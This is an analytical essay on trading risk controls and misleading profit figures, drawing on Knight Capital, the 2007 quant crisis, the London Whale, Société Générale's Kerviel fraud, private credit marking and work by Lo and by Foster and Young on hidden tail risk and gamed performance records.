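RTS 6 also requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk function independent of that trader to monitor it in real time. ESMA does not consider the head of the trading desk independent. An IT department also lacks the powers needed to challenge a trader, although at Knight the technology staff mainly handled the crisis.

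Finally, firms need a kill switch, which the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys describes as the ability to withdraw all unexecuted orders immediately. A kill switch lets a firm act faster, but it doesn't reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one after five minutes, at the morning's average pace it would still have held about $740 million of unwanted positions. A proportional loss would have been about $50 million instead of $460 million.

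### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

More than a decade after Knight's failure, most firms have such controls, but supervisors still find many that are badly set or poorly maintained. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees brokers in the United States, lists firms whose limits made no sense for their business and firms that could not document why they had chosen them. A billion-dollar limit on a desk that never holds more than ten million dollars would meet a requirement to have a limit, but it would stop almost no trades.

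FINRA found that some firms lacked adequate procedures for changing limits during the day, such as requiring approval, recording the reason or making sure that temporary increases expired. This is a serious gap because traders are most likely to ask for a higher limit when they are about to reach the existing one. FINRA also found that some firms exempted certain types of order from their checks. Knight had similarly exempted orders that arrived before the opening auction from its price cap, and the 212 orders were among them.

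Other firms relied on outside vendors' tools without understanding how they worked, or let an exchange set their limits. FINRA does not say how many firms had each failing, so its list shows what goes wrong but not how often.

The European findings are similar. After a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022, ESMA and national supervisors reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. They found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that practices were "often divergent and not always robust". Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined the self-assessments of ten firms that trade with their own money in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*. Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* reports that governance had improved since a similar review in 2018, but that the FCA still found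 material weaknesses in compliance oversight, testing and the detection of market abuse. The FCA used formal attestations to make sure two firms improved, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request.

These firms all have prices, profit and loss figures and a strong financial reason to avoid a disaster like Knight's, but they still need outsiders to check that their limits would work. The daily figure does not test the controls, because a limit that is far too high does not affect profit until the day the firm needs it.

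### August 2007, when stopping was expensive

A firm can also stop a strategy that it should have kept. In 2007, a group of hedge funds was using computer models to buy some shares and sell short an equal amount of others, so that market-wide movements would roughly cancel out. These funds had been among the most consistent in the industry, but in the second week of August they lost large sums on three successive days, then recovered much of the money on the fourth.

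The funds did not publish their positions, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it buys the US shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. The basic version holds a dollar of shares bought and a dollar sold short for each dollar of capital. The version with leverage of 8 to 1 holds four dollars of each, which they considered more realistic for the time. Compounding the leveraged returns gives the last column:

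| Day | Basic version | Leverage of 8 to 1 | What 100 dollars became, with leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | 95.4 |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | 84.6 |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | 74.9 |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | 92.6 |

The three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, measured by the strategy's volatility in 2006, which is far beyond the usual statistical thresholds for alarm. But a fund that closed all its positions on Thursday evening would have kept 74.9% of its money, while one that did nothing would have had 92.6% a day later.

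Khandani and Lo think the trouble began when at least one large fund quickly sold a similar portfolio, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Many of those funds then reduced their positions, by choice or because they had exceeded their lenders' limits, causing further losses on Thursday. Friday's rebound suggests that forced selling had pushed prices away from their normal levels and that the strategy still worked.

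When many firms hold the same positions, one firm's sales increase the losses of all the others, so a loss limit that is sensible for each firm alone can make matters worse for the whole group. The loss equation leaves out this feedback. It takes the rate of loss as given and treats the cost of closing positions as something the firm pays afterwards.

Daily marking probably both hastened the selling and helped to end it. Lenders base credit on the value of a fund's holdings, so funds that hold continuously priced shares can face demands for cash more often than funds with hard-to-value assets. But Khandani and Lo also suspect that visible prices helped other investors see what was happening, and that losses in privately traded contracts would have been larger and slower to reverse.

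Khandani and Lo stress that the evidence is indirect. They had no access to the funds' records, and their strategy ignores trading costs. It also wasn't obvious on Thursday evening that holding on was right. Their follow-up paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007? Evidence from factors and transactions data*, used other simulated portfolios and found signs of trouble from July until the end of the year.

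A fund that sold everything on Tuesday evening would have done better than one that held on, keeping 95.4 dollars before trading costs. But Tuesday's loss was only a little over twice the strategy's usual daily standard deviation, and chance alone produces a day like that in most years. A limit tight enough to stop the strategy on Tuesday would have raised false alarms in other years, and the fund would have paid to sell and buy back each time.

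### Stopping orders and closing positions

A firm can halt new orders without selling what it already holds, and the two decisions need different rules. At Knight, every further order from the faulty server was a mistake. If the alarm had been false, ten minutes without the router would have delayed some orders and annoyed customers, which is minor compared with a loss averaging about 10 million dollars a minute. A program can reasonably halt orders by itself as soon as a position or loss reaches a limit. Selling a large portfolio is harder to undo, and in August 2007 the sale could cost more than the loss it was meant to prevent. A person should usually make that decision, if there is time.

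The person monitoring losses needs the authority to stop a strategy before anyone has found the cause of a loss. A trader who believes in the strategy will often have a plausible reason to wait, and in August 2007 that reason would have been correct. Someone outside the desk is better placed to decide whether the firm can afford for the trader to be wrong.

The firm also needs positions that it can close at a tolerable price. Most trading positions can be sold, whereas some actions an AI agent might take can't be reversed. But a loss limit of 5 million dollars offers little protection if closing the position would cost another 20 million. Firms therefore need to limit each position relative to the share's normal trading volume, as well as in dollars. Borrowing less also gives managers more time to decide. Over the three bad days in August 2007, the simulated strategy lost about 7% of its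 capital in the basic version and 25% with leverage of 8 to 1. Lenders are much less likely to force a fund to sell after a 7% loss.

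## When are the daily numbers wrong?

Loss limits and alarms act on the reported figure, so they fail if it is false. A trader can falsify the daily result by misstating either the prices used to value the positions or the positions themselves. Traders at JPMorgan used false prices to hide part of a loss in 2012. A trader at the French bank Société Générale hid a much larger gamble until January 2008 by recording false positions.

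Hiding losses with false prices takes more effort than hiding them with fictitious trades. An overstatement distorts the daily profit only when its size changes. If a trader overstated the book by 5 million dollars yesterday and does so again today, the two errors cancel and today's profit is correct. To hide a loss of 5 million every day for ten trading days, the trader must overstate the book by 5 million on the first day and by 50 million on the tenth, using marks further and further from what anyone would pay. A fictitious trade needs no such daily adjustment. If a trader owns 10,000 shares and records a fictitious sale of 10,000, that sale offsets every later gain or loss on the real shares, even though every mark is correct.

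Honest mistakes in prices or positions can overstate or understate profit, and they happen at no particular time. But a trader whose bonus depends on the result has a reason to overstate it, especially when the book is losing money, which is when managers most need a true figure. Traders also tend to know when the checks take place, so they can time misstatements to avoid them.

### The London Whale

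JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. Its London team also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely investors think companies are to default on debt. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the portfolio's net size tripled to $157 billion in early 2012. Its trades were so large that people in the market called the trader behind them the London Whale.

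These contracts had no official closing price. Dealers quoted a bid, at which they would buy, and a higher offer, at which they would sell, and the team normally marked its positions halfway between the two. As losses grew, it moved its marks towards whichever end of the range favoured the book. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations dated the first departures from the midpoint to late January, while the SEC dated the concealment to March. The SEC alleged that a senior trader told a junior one to use the most aggressive end of the dealers' range and, on several occasions, gave him a target for the day's loss. If so, the traders chose the result first and then found marks to produce it. US authorities charged both men in 2013 but dropped the cases in 2017, so no court ruled on the allegations against them. JPMorgan admitted the facts in its own settlement with the SEC.

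Small changes in the marks were enough to hide the loss because the portfolio was so large. Suppose dealers bid 99.0 for a contract and offer it at 99.8. Marking it at 99.8 instead of the midpoint, 99.4, overstates its value by about 0.4%, or about $630 million on $157 billion of contracts. The real portfolio mixed many contracts with different spreads, but the hidden loss was about this size. JPMorgan first reported a first-quarter loss of $719 million on the portfolio, then restated its accounts in July to add another $660 million, nearly half of the corrected total.

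The Chief Investment Office had its own valuation control group to verify prices independently. According to the SEC, senior managers learned from internal reviews in the spring that the group was woefully ineffective and too close to the traders. The group's method was also poorly suited to catching this kind of mismarking, because a mark at the edge of the dealers' range could pass if it fell within a tolerance around the group's own price.

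A tolerance is reasonable for a single mark, since nobody knows the exact value of a rarely traded contract. But the checkers also needed to look at the direction of the errors. If honest marks are equally likely to fall on either side of the midpoint, ten unrelated marks will all favour the book about once in a thousand times. Marks on similar contracts are related, so the real odds are less extreme, but a consistent lean should still be explained. The group's own comparison showed a gap of 512 million dollars between the traders' marks and midpoint prices at the end of March. Yet the bank's controller reviewed the marks in May and concluded they were consistent with industry practice.

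False marks don't explain most of the damage. The portfolio eventually lost at least 6.2 billion dollars, more than nine times the amount hidden in the first quarter, and managers had many other warnings. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels between January and April. When the portfolio broke a limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day, the bank adopted a new model that roughly halved the estimate. The head of the office did not tell the traders to stop trading until 23 March. By then the positions were too big to sell quickly, and they kept losing money.

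The bank's supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, was poorly informed too. At one point JPMorgan stopped sending it the investment bank's daily profit and loss reports, on the orders of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. Those reports did not cover the Chief Investment Office and would not have revealed the Whale's losses. The supervisor also failed to notice when some of the Chief Investment Office's regular reports stopped arriving.

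The firms on the other side of the trades helped expose the marks. Parties to such contracts exchange collateral as values change, so they have to agree roughly on what each contract is worth. A counterparty has a strong reason to object to a mark that favours JPMorgan, because accepting it loses money. Collateral disputes peaked at $690 million and drew in senior risk managers. JPMorgan's own investment bank was marking the same kinds of contract at different prices. In May the bank's deputy chief risk officer ordered the Chief Investment Office to use midpoints from an independent pricing service, as the investment bank did. That settled the disputes in the counterparties' favour and ended the mismarking.

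But the disputes came late, after newspapers had written in early April about the Whale's huge positions. The bank restated its accounts only after investigators had gone through the traders' emails and recorded calls.

### Fictitious trades at Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel worked on a Société Générale desk that sold clients warrants, which resemble options, and hedged the risk. From 2005 he also made unauthorised bets on share prices, and later on share indices, mostly through futures. He falsified the positions recorded in the book, not their prices. Futures are about the hardest instrument to misprice, since the exchange sets the settlement price.

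Société Générale's internal investigation, *Mission Green* (2008), describes three methods of concealment. The main one was to enter a fictitious trade that offset a real position. The investigators found 947 of these. If Kerviel had a real short position of 30 billion euros in index futures, a 1% fall in the index would earn 300 million euros. A fictitious purchase of the same size would show a loss of 300 million, so the reported result would barely move.

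Kerviel also hid profits or losses he had already realised by recording a purchase and a sale of the same number of shares at different prices. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in the solar company Solarworld at 63 euros and a sale of the same number at 53. The pair left no position but created a fictitious loss of 22.7 million euros. The investigators found 115 trades of this kind. They also found at least nine false provisions (manual adjustments to a valuation). Staff checked provisions only at the end of the month, so Kerviel could enter one during the month and remove it before the check.

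Much of what Kerviel hid was profit. By the end of 2007 the concealed trades had made about 1.5 billion euros, while Kerviel's official result for the year was 43 million. Reporting the full gain would have exposed the trades as much as a loss would, because nobody could earn that much within the desk's limits. In January 2008 a single false provision cut the valuation by 1.486 billion euros.

The first fictitious trades appeared in July 2005, so the concealment lasted about two and a half years. The hidden positions were in the millions of euros at first and did not pass 140 million until 2007. Then they grew very fast:

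| Date | Hidden position in index futures |
|---|---|
| End of February 2007 | 2.6 billion euros, betting on a fall |
| End of March 2007 | about 5.5 billion, betting on a fall |
| End of June 2007 | 28 billion, betting on a fall |
| End of October 2007 | 30 billion, betting on a fall |
| 18 January 2008 | 49 billion, betting on a rise |

Kerviel closed out his first large position in August 2007 and the next in November. His final position was nearly 400 times the desk's market risk limit of 125 million euros. The desk manager checked that limit properly, according to Société Générale, but the risk system had already netted the fictitious trades against the real ones.

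A fictitious trade has no one on the other side, so it should be discovered as soon as someone tries to confirm it. Kerviel chose trades that nobody would try to confirm for a while. Some began weeks in the future, and by market custom the bank confirmed those only a few days before they took effect. Others were with a subsidiary of the bank, and staff reconciled those once a month. Many listed a placeholder such as "pending" instead of a real counterparty. Kerviel cancelled each trade before the check was due and entered a new one. The bank had no control for detecting when a trader cancelled an unusual number of trades.

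### The missed alerts

Société Générale counted 39 alerts that were directly linked to the fraud and could have exposed it. Staff mostly followed their procedures, but these required them to resolve anomalies, and a cancelled trade or a plausible explanation was enough. Kerviel supplied both, and seven times he backed up an explanation with a forged email. Different departments handled different types of trade, so few people saw him use the same trick more than once.

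Other warnings were easy to see. Kerviel's official earnings were six times those of the previous year. They included 25 million euros from trading for the bank's own account, of which the investigators could trace only about 3 million to the legitimate strategy. In November 2007 the futures exchange Eurex wrote to the bank twice about Kerviel's activity, and mentioned a purchase of 6,000 contracts, worth nearly 1.2 billion euros, in two hours. The compliance staff passed Kerviel's explanations to the desk manager, who did not react.

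Supervision was weakest just as the positions became very large. Kerviel's manager left in January 2007, and the desk had no replacement until April. For most of that time, its most senior trader approved the monthly results without effectively checking the desk. In March, Kerviel himself approved the results of the main book he traded.

Futures losses must be paid in cash every day, so the payments should have exposed Kerviel's trading. But a back-office team made one payment a day to each clearer, covering all of the bank's traders, so his gains and losses were not visible separately. The team checked that this total matched the clearer's bill. A breakdown by account arrived every day, but nobody analysed it. It would have shown that Kerviel's account made up about a quarter of the bank's net futures deposits at that clearer, on average, from April 2007, and up to 60% in early November.

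A routine calculation of how much capital the bank needed finally exposed the fraud. In early January 2008 Kerviel changed the counterparty on eight fictitious trades from the subsidiary to an outside broker. The broker had no collateral agreement with the bank, so the trades looked like a very large credit risk. When staff asked about them, Kerviel cancelled the trades on 9 January, and the alert went away. But the bank had copied its trades for the calculation the day before, and he could not alter the copy. On 15 January the calculation produced an absurdly high figure, and the accountants kept asking questions. Kerviel then named a different counterparty and produced a forged email from it. On Saturday 19 January the bank telephoned that counterparty and learned that the trades did not exist.

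Société Générale sold the positions over the next three trading days and lost 6.4 billion euros on them, or 4.9 billion after counting the hidden profit from 2007.

### Assets that hardly trade

Marks can also be late without any dishonesty. Levine (2026), in *Private Credit Gets Marked Down*, imagines lending a software company 100 dollars for five years at 8% interest. The next day investors become nervous about software, and yields on similar companies' loans rise by half a percentage point. If the lender values the loan at a yield of 8.5%, with interest paid once a year, it is worth about 98.03 dollars. But nobody has traded the loan, and the borrower is still paying. A lender who leaves the mark at 100 until there is more evidence isn't obviously cheating.

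If many valuers wait like this, the marks become smooth. Suppose a loan's true value falls from 100 to 80 and stays there, and each quarter the valuer closes 40% of the gap between the old mark and the true value:

| Quarter after the fall | True value | Mark | Loss reported that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 92.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 80 | 87.2 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 80 | 84.3 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 80 | 82.6 | 1.7 |

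After a year the mark is still too high, and what was one sudden loss looks like a gentle decline. The same habit makes ordinary fluctuations look smaller. If true returns are independent from quarter to quarter and the valuer closes a fraction w of the gap each time, then

reported volatility = true volatility × √(w / (2 − w))

When w is 0.4, reported volatility is half the true figure. Average returns over many years barely change, so a Sharpe ratio calculated from these quarterly marks roughly doubles. Managers would think the investment much safer than it is. They would also misjudge how long to wait before deciding it had gone wrong, because tests for a lost edge assume that each result is independent of the last.

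Loans to the software company Medallia are a recent example of how far estimates can differ. They are private credit, meaning that investment funds lend directly to companies and usually hold the loans instead of trading them. According to Bloomberg's *Apollo, KKR See Record-Wide Gap on Valuing Stressed Private Loan* (2025), a fund managed by Apollo valued its Medallia loan at 77 cents on the dollar, while a fund co-managed by KKR and Future Standard valued the same loan at 91 cents. For every $100 million lent, the Apollo fund was reporting a loss of $23 million and the other fund a loss of $9 million.

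A third lender, Blackstone, moved towards the lower figure. Its fund cut its mark on the loan from 87 cents in June 2025 to about 78 by the following February, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone Private Debt Fund Sees More Stress in Software Asset* (2026). By August 2026 the lenders had taken control of Medallia, wiping out about 5.1 billion dollars that the private equity firm Thoma Bravo had invested, according to Erel and Javed's *Rethinking Risk And Value In Private Credit Disputes* (2026). The outcome makes the lower mark look more accurate, but it doesn't establish what the loan was worth nine months earlier, when the company might still have recovered.

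The gap also doesn't show that anyone mismarked the loan. Houlihan Lokey's *Understanding Fair Value in Private Credit* (2026) explains how two lenders can reach different marks in good faith. One may have received audited accounts two weeks before the quarter ended while the other is still using management's older estimate, or one may have an observer on the borrower's board. Houlihan Lokey is a valuation firm and has an interest in defending valuation practice, but these differences are real. An investor who compares two funds' results is therefore partly comparing how well informed their managers are.

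People disagree about how common the problem is. KBRA's *Private Credit* argues that a few large gaps are isolated incidents and don't justify conclusions about the whole sector. PIMCO's *What BDC Markets Are Signaling About Private Credit Valuations* (2026) argues that marks remain high compared with those on traded loans, despite growing signs of distress. Both firms have a commercial interest, since KBRA, a rating agency, rates lenders in the sector and PIMCO, a bond manager, competes with them for investors' money.

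Sudden write-downs have become more common. Business development companies are US funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized firms. In the first quarter of 2026, they cut their marks by more than 15% of face value on loans to 135 borrowers, up from 88 the quarter before, according to the credit data firm Octus (2026). These loans totaled $9 billion. Some of the cuts surely reflect new trouble, particularly among software companies, where Reuters' *US private credit firms mark down more loans* (2026) also found stress. But a loan rarely loses that much value on one day at the end of a quarter, so some of the losses had probably built up earlier, while the marks stayed high.

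### Checks that the trader cannot supply

The obvious remedy for mismarking is to take marks from an outside source, and this worked at JPMorgan once the bank insisted on it. It is less reliable when the source has little information. A pricing service that averages a few dealers' guesses about a rarely traded contract will produce a number that looks precise but has a wide margin of error. A midpoint price can also overvalue a position as large as the Whale's.

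Independent verification can deal with some of this if the checkers add up the differences they find. Fifty slightly favourable marks may each pass even though the differences add up to a serious loss. The checkers also need the authority to overrule a trader. But they can't recover information that doesn't exist. For a private loan, they may be reading the same borrower's accounts as the person who made the original mark. Comparing several lenders' marks helps more, and Bloomberg could do this for Medallia because the lenders were funds that file their valuations publicly.

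To catch false positions, a firm has to confirm trades with the counterparty, using contact details that the trader did not provide. A forwarded email is poor evidence, as Société Générale found. The firm also has to confirm the kinds of trades that a dishonest trader would choose to fake, including internal trades, trades with distant start dates and trades cancelled before anyone confirmed them. Even then, confirmation verifies only the trades on the firm's books. A trader could leave a real losing trade off the books, and the firm might learn of it only when the counterparty asked for money.

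Cash margin helps expose fictitious trades, because the clearing house demands payment only on real positions. This works only if someone compares each trader's cash flows with their reported profit. For example, an official profit of 43 million euros for the year does not fit with futures that really made about 1.5 billion. Daily cash flows don't help with a private loan, because no cash changes hands between interest payments. Collateral on private contracts requires the two sides to agree on a price, so it works best as a check when the other side has good information of its own.

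The daily figure is only as independent as the prices and positions that go into it. A firm can test this by asking who could change each input without anyone else's approval. Kerviel's futures had some of the most reliable prices in finance, but he could add and delete trades alone, so for over two years he largely decided what the bank saw. The same question applies to an AI agent that reports on its own work, and it matters more there if the report is the only input.

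## What can accurate numbers fail to show the firm?

A firm's profit and loss can mislead it even when every price and position is right. Accurate results can come from a strategy with heavy tail risk, meaning exposure to a rare, very large loss that does not appear in the results on ordinary days. They can also come from unauthorised conduct that happens to make money.

### A fund that sold insurance against crashes

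Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, invented a hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners and gave it one simple trading rule. Applying the rule to actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999 produced this record:

| | Fund | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
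| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The fund's Sharpe ratio nearly matches that of the hypothetical strategy used earlier to calculate detection delays. Over eight years, it puts the average return about 5.5 standard errors above zero, so the fund would easily pass an ordinary statistical test.

The rule was to sell put options. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike, so it works like insurance against a fall. Every month the fund sold puts on the S&P 500 with strikes about 7% below the current level and no more than three months to run. It started with $10 million and sold about as many puts as the exchange's deposit requirements allowed. This takes no skill at forecasting, and Lo remarks that few investors would pay hedge fund fees for it if they knew what the fund was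 doing.

The fund made its first trade on 20 December 1991, when the index stood at 387.04. It sold 2,300 option contracts with a strike of 360, expiring in March, at 4.625 per unit of the index. Each contract covered 100 units, so the buyers paid about $1.06 million. Four weeks later the index had risen to 418.86 and the option price had fallen to 1.125. The fund recorded a profit of $805,000, or 8.1% of its capital.

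That profit was real, because at the January price the fund could have bought the options back and kept the difference. But the fund had also taken on an obligation that could have cost far more. The terms of the contracts give the result for any level of the index at expiry:

| Change in the index by March | Result of the first trade |
|---|---|
| Any rise, or a fall of up to 7% | +$1.1 million |
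| Fall of 10% | −$1.6 million |
| Fall of 15% | −$6.1 million |
| Fall of 20% | −$10.5 million |

A 20% fall would have cost more than the fund's entire capital. The S&P 500 had fallen by about that much on a single day in October 1987.

An accurate mark gives little warning of this because a price is a kind of average. The 4.625 that buyers paid already allowed for a possible crash, weighted by how likely they thought it was. A small chance of a huge loss can have the same price as a large chance of a small loss, and daily profit and loss records only changes in price.

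The fund's losses in August and September 1998, around the time of Russia's default, were a hint of its risk. It lost 32% while the index fell by 14% in total. But the fund gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November and finished the year up 87.3%, so anyone judging it by annual results would have seen one of its best years.

A firm can look for this kind of risk by measuring separately how a fund responds to rising and falling markets. Lo did this for indexes of real hedge funds from 1996 to 1999. The index for funds holding emerging-market shares gained only about 0.16% for each 1% rise in the S&P 500, which makes it look almost independent of the market, but it lost about 1.49% for each 1% fall. The method needs a record that includes some substantial falls, which a fund that began selling options in a calm period would not have.

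### Why a longer record is not enough

If a disaster strikes in 5% of years, an investigator could estimate that probability by counting the years in which it happened. With p for the true probability and T for the number of years, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p) / T). To get it down to one percentage point, the investigator needs

T = 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475 years

Even after 475 years, the usual margin of two standard errors would give a range of 3% to 7%. The fund's record covers eight years, and a period of that length would contain no disaster about two times in three.

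Daily data can show how often common losses occur, but the losses that ruin a firm are much rarer. Suppose the firm wants to estimate a loss's frequency with a standard error of a fifth of the true value. If days are independent, this takes 475 trading days for a loss that occurs on one day in 20, and about 25,000 trading days, or 99 years, for a loss that occurs on one day in 1,000.

Banks often avoid this problem by assuming that profits follow a normal distribution. They then need only the average and the volatility, and daily marks measure volatility well. Lo warns that hedge fund returns are far from normally distributed. For the invented fund, a normal distribution with the same average and volatility would produce a month as bad as August 1998 about once in 1,100 years, but the next month was almost as bad.

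Value at risk, the measure whose limit JPMorgan's London team broke in 2012, has a related weakness because it usually combines all market conditions in one figure. Lo gives the example of a portfolio with a value at risk of $10 million for the coming week. It may be more useful to know that the figure is $100 million if the S&P 500 falls by 5% or more, and $1 million otherwise.

Past results can also make a group of strategies look safer than it is. Suppose the returns of two funds are normally uncorrelated, but in one period out of 1,000 a shock hits both, with ten times the variance of their separate fluctuations. Lo calculates that the correlation between their returns over the whole record would be just under 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero. In the period of the shock, the same formulas give about 0.91. A firm that relied on the first number might think it had spread its risk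 over many independent strategies, when a single event could hit them all.

### A copied record

Some managers may sell hidden insurance without realising it, but a manager with no skill can also do it deliberately to look skilled. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) gives the example of a manager named Oz, who opens a $100 million fund and promises to beat one-year government debt by 10% a year.

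Oz sells binary options, which pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing otherwise. The event might be an unusually large rise in the S&P 500 by the end of the year, with the threshold set so that the market puts its probability at 10%. Each option pays $1 million, so its fair price is $100,000. Oz keeps enough money to pay every buyer in full, including the money received for the options. If c is the number sold, then in millions of dollars

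c = 100 + 0.1c

so c is about 111. Oz puts the whole $111 million into government bills that pay 4%.

In nine years out of ten the event doesn't happen, and the fund ends the year with $115.5 million, a 15.5% return. In the tenth, the buyers take $111 million and leave the investors with about $4.5 million of interest. The investors' average return before fees is roughly what they would have earned by buying the bills themselves.

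Oz charges typical hedge fund fees of 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above the benchmark. In a good year the fees come to about 4.3% of the fund, and the investors' money grows by 11.2% after fees. This growth almost exactly offsets the 10% chance of collapse, so the expected size of the fund at the start of each year stays near $100 million. With a 90% chance of earning 4.3% of that, Oz can expect about $3.9 million in fees each year, or more than $19 million over five years. There is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that the fund survives all five years without anyone finding out.

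Daily marking would make this scheme harder to hide. If share prices rose in the spring and the chance of a payout went from 10% to 30%, each option would be worth $300,000 instead of $100,000. The fund would have to report a loss of about $22 million months before the options expired. An investor who saw only annual results would miss this.

Oz could hide the risk from daily marking by selling options that last only a day. A 10% annual chance of collapse, spread evenly over 252 trading days, is about 1 in 2,400 each day. The fund would report a small, steady gain every evening until the day it lost almost everything. Foster and Young note that the length of the reporting period doesn't affect their result. A manager who has to match a skilled rival's results daily instead of yearly has the same chance of getting through the year without a collapse.

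### The theorem and its limits

Foster and Young prove that such copying works for any record a manager might want. Let x be the multiple by which a manager beats the benchmark in one period, so that 1.03 means 3% better. A manager with no skill can produce any series x₁, x₂, …, x_T, with each multiple at least 1, with probability

1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

No skill here means that the expected multiple is exactly 1, whatever the manager does.

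The proof generalises Oz's trick. Measure everything relative to the benchmark, and suppose the fund is worth w at the start of a period and the manager wants it to be worth x × w at the end. The manager sells binary options that each pay 1 with probability 1 − 1/x, and so receives 1 − 1/x for each. To be able to pay every buyer, the number sold, c, must satisfy

w + c(1 − 1/x) = c

which gives c = x × w. With probability 1/x the options expire worthless, and the fund keeps all x × w. Otherwise the buyers take everything. The manager repeats this each period with the next target, and multiplying the chances of success gives the theorem. In Oz's case 1/x is 0.9.

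The formula gives the chance that a manager who copies a steady annual excess return avoids exposure for a given time:

| Excess return per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

False claims are hardest to expose when they are modest. Someone who pretends to beat the benchmark by 3% a year has about a three-in-four chance of still having a perfect record after ten years.

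The proof assumes that the manager can always find buyers at a fair price and pays no trading costs, so a real imitator would do somewhat worse. It also doesn't show how many managers behave this way. Foster and Young cite a 2004 study by Agarwal and Naik, which found that many funds investing in shares had returns resembling those from selling put options on the S&P 500. Foster and Young point out that this doesn't prove the managers were doing so knowingly. A program that searches past prices for the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio could choose a similar strategy without anyone intending to deceive.

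If an unskilled manager's fund is expected to grow only as much as the benchmark, the chance that it ends with 20 times the benchmark's growth is at most one in 20, whatever the betting strategy. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) bases a test of skill on this principle, known as the Markov inequality. The test remains valid even when a strategy risks losses that have not yet happened. In its simplest form, however, a fund that beat the benchmark by 10% a year would need 31 years to reach 20 times the benchmark's growth, and one that beat it by 3% would need about 101.

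Foster and colleagues strengthen the test by calculating what an investor would have made by holding the asset with borrowed money, after paying to insure against ruin. They apply it to Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, whose shares have done very well for decades. Taken alone, a record that good would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising without real outperformance. But people study Berkshire because it did so well. If it was the best of 500 shares, the corrected probability is 0.475, so the record is not evidence of real outperformance.

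### Why pay does not solve the problem

One remedy is to make managers share the losses. Suppose each manager must post a $10 million deposit, which the investors keep if the fund collapses. A skilled manager who can reliably double money over the life of the contract could make $10 million by investing the deposit privately instead. To attract that manager, the investors must offer a fee of more than $10 million for doubling the fund, perhaps $12 million.

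An unskilled manager can copy the doubling with a probability of one half. The copier collects $12 million if it works and loses the $10 million deposit if it fails, so the expected gain is $1 million. Foster and Young show that any penalty large enough to keep out unskilled managers who don't mind risk also keeps out all the skilled ones. Many people would refuse an even chance of losing $10 million, however, so penalties probably deter some imitators in practice.

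The published version of this work, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), extends the argument to postponed bonuses and to clawbacks, which let a firm recover pay after a later loss. It concludes that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. The proposed reforms would not stop managers from gaming their pay unless the people paying them could also see their positions and strategies.

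### Seeing the positions

A person who can see Lo's first trade can understand it without eight years of returns. The book contains 2,300 sold put options, and a risk officer can calculate within minutes how much the firm would lose on them if the index fell by 20%. This is a stress test, in which the firm revalues today's positions as if a large market move had already happened.

A stress test doesn't give the probability of the move, so it doesn't solve the 475-year problem. But the firm can limit its loss from such a move without knowing how likely the move is. If managers had capped the loss from a 20% fall at $2 million, the fund could have sold only about 437 of those options instead of 2,300. Its profits and its losses in a crash would both have been much smaller.

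Somebody still has to choose the right scenario. A firm that tested only for falling markets would find nothing wrong with Oz's fund, which collapses when share prices rise a lot. In that case, reading the contracts is safer than imagining scenarios, because the contracts cap what Oz could owe at $111 million.

Outside investors in a hedge fund often see only its returns, because managers guard their strategies closely. A bank or trading firm has all its own traders' positions in its systems the same evening. It is therefore much better placed to detect tail risk than the investors in Foster and Young's example, even if both receive equally accurate profit figures.

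Positions can also mislead. Lo describes a second invented fund that holds 500 securities and no options. When the price of one stock falls from 40.25 to 36.50 in a week, the fund increases its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. The fund is following a formula that imitates the sale of a two-year put option on 10 million shares with a strike of 25, so it buys more whenever the price falls and sells whenever it rises. Judged from the positions alone, the purchase looks like a trader buying a bargain.

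Revaluing the 33,013 shares at a price of 20 gives a loss of about $540,000. But if the price fell gradually to 20 over the two years, the fund would keep buying as it fell and lose roughly $50 million on this one stock. An ordinary stress test leaves out most of that loss because it keeps the holdings fixed while the price moves. To find this risk, the firm has to run the trading rule on a long series of falling prices and record what it would buy. This should be easier with an algorithm than with a human trader, whose rule may exist only in the trader's head.

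### Two Sigma's altered models

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses computer models to forecast securities prices and decide what to trade. According to the SEC's January 2025 order against the firm, an employee altered 14 live models without authorisation between November 2021 and August 2023. As a result, some funds made over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, while others lost about $165 million.

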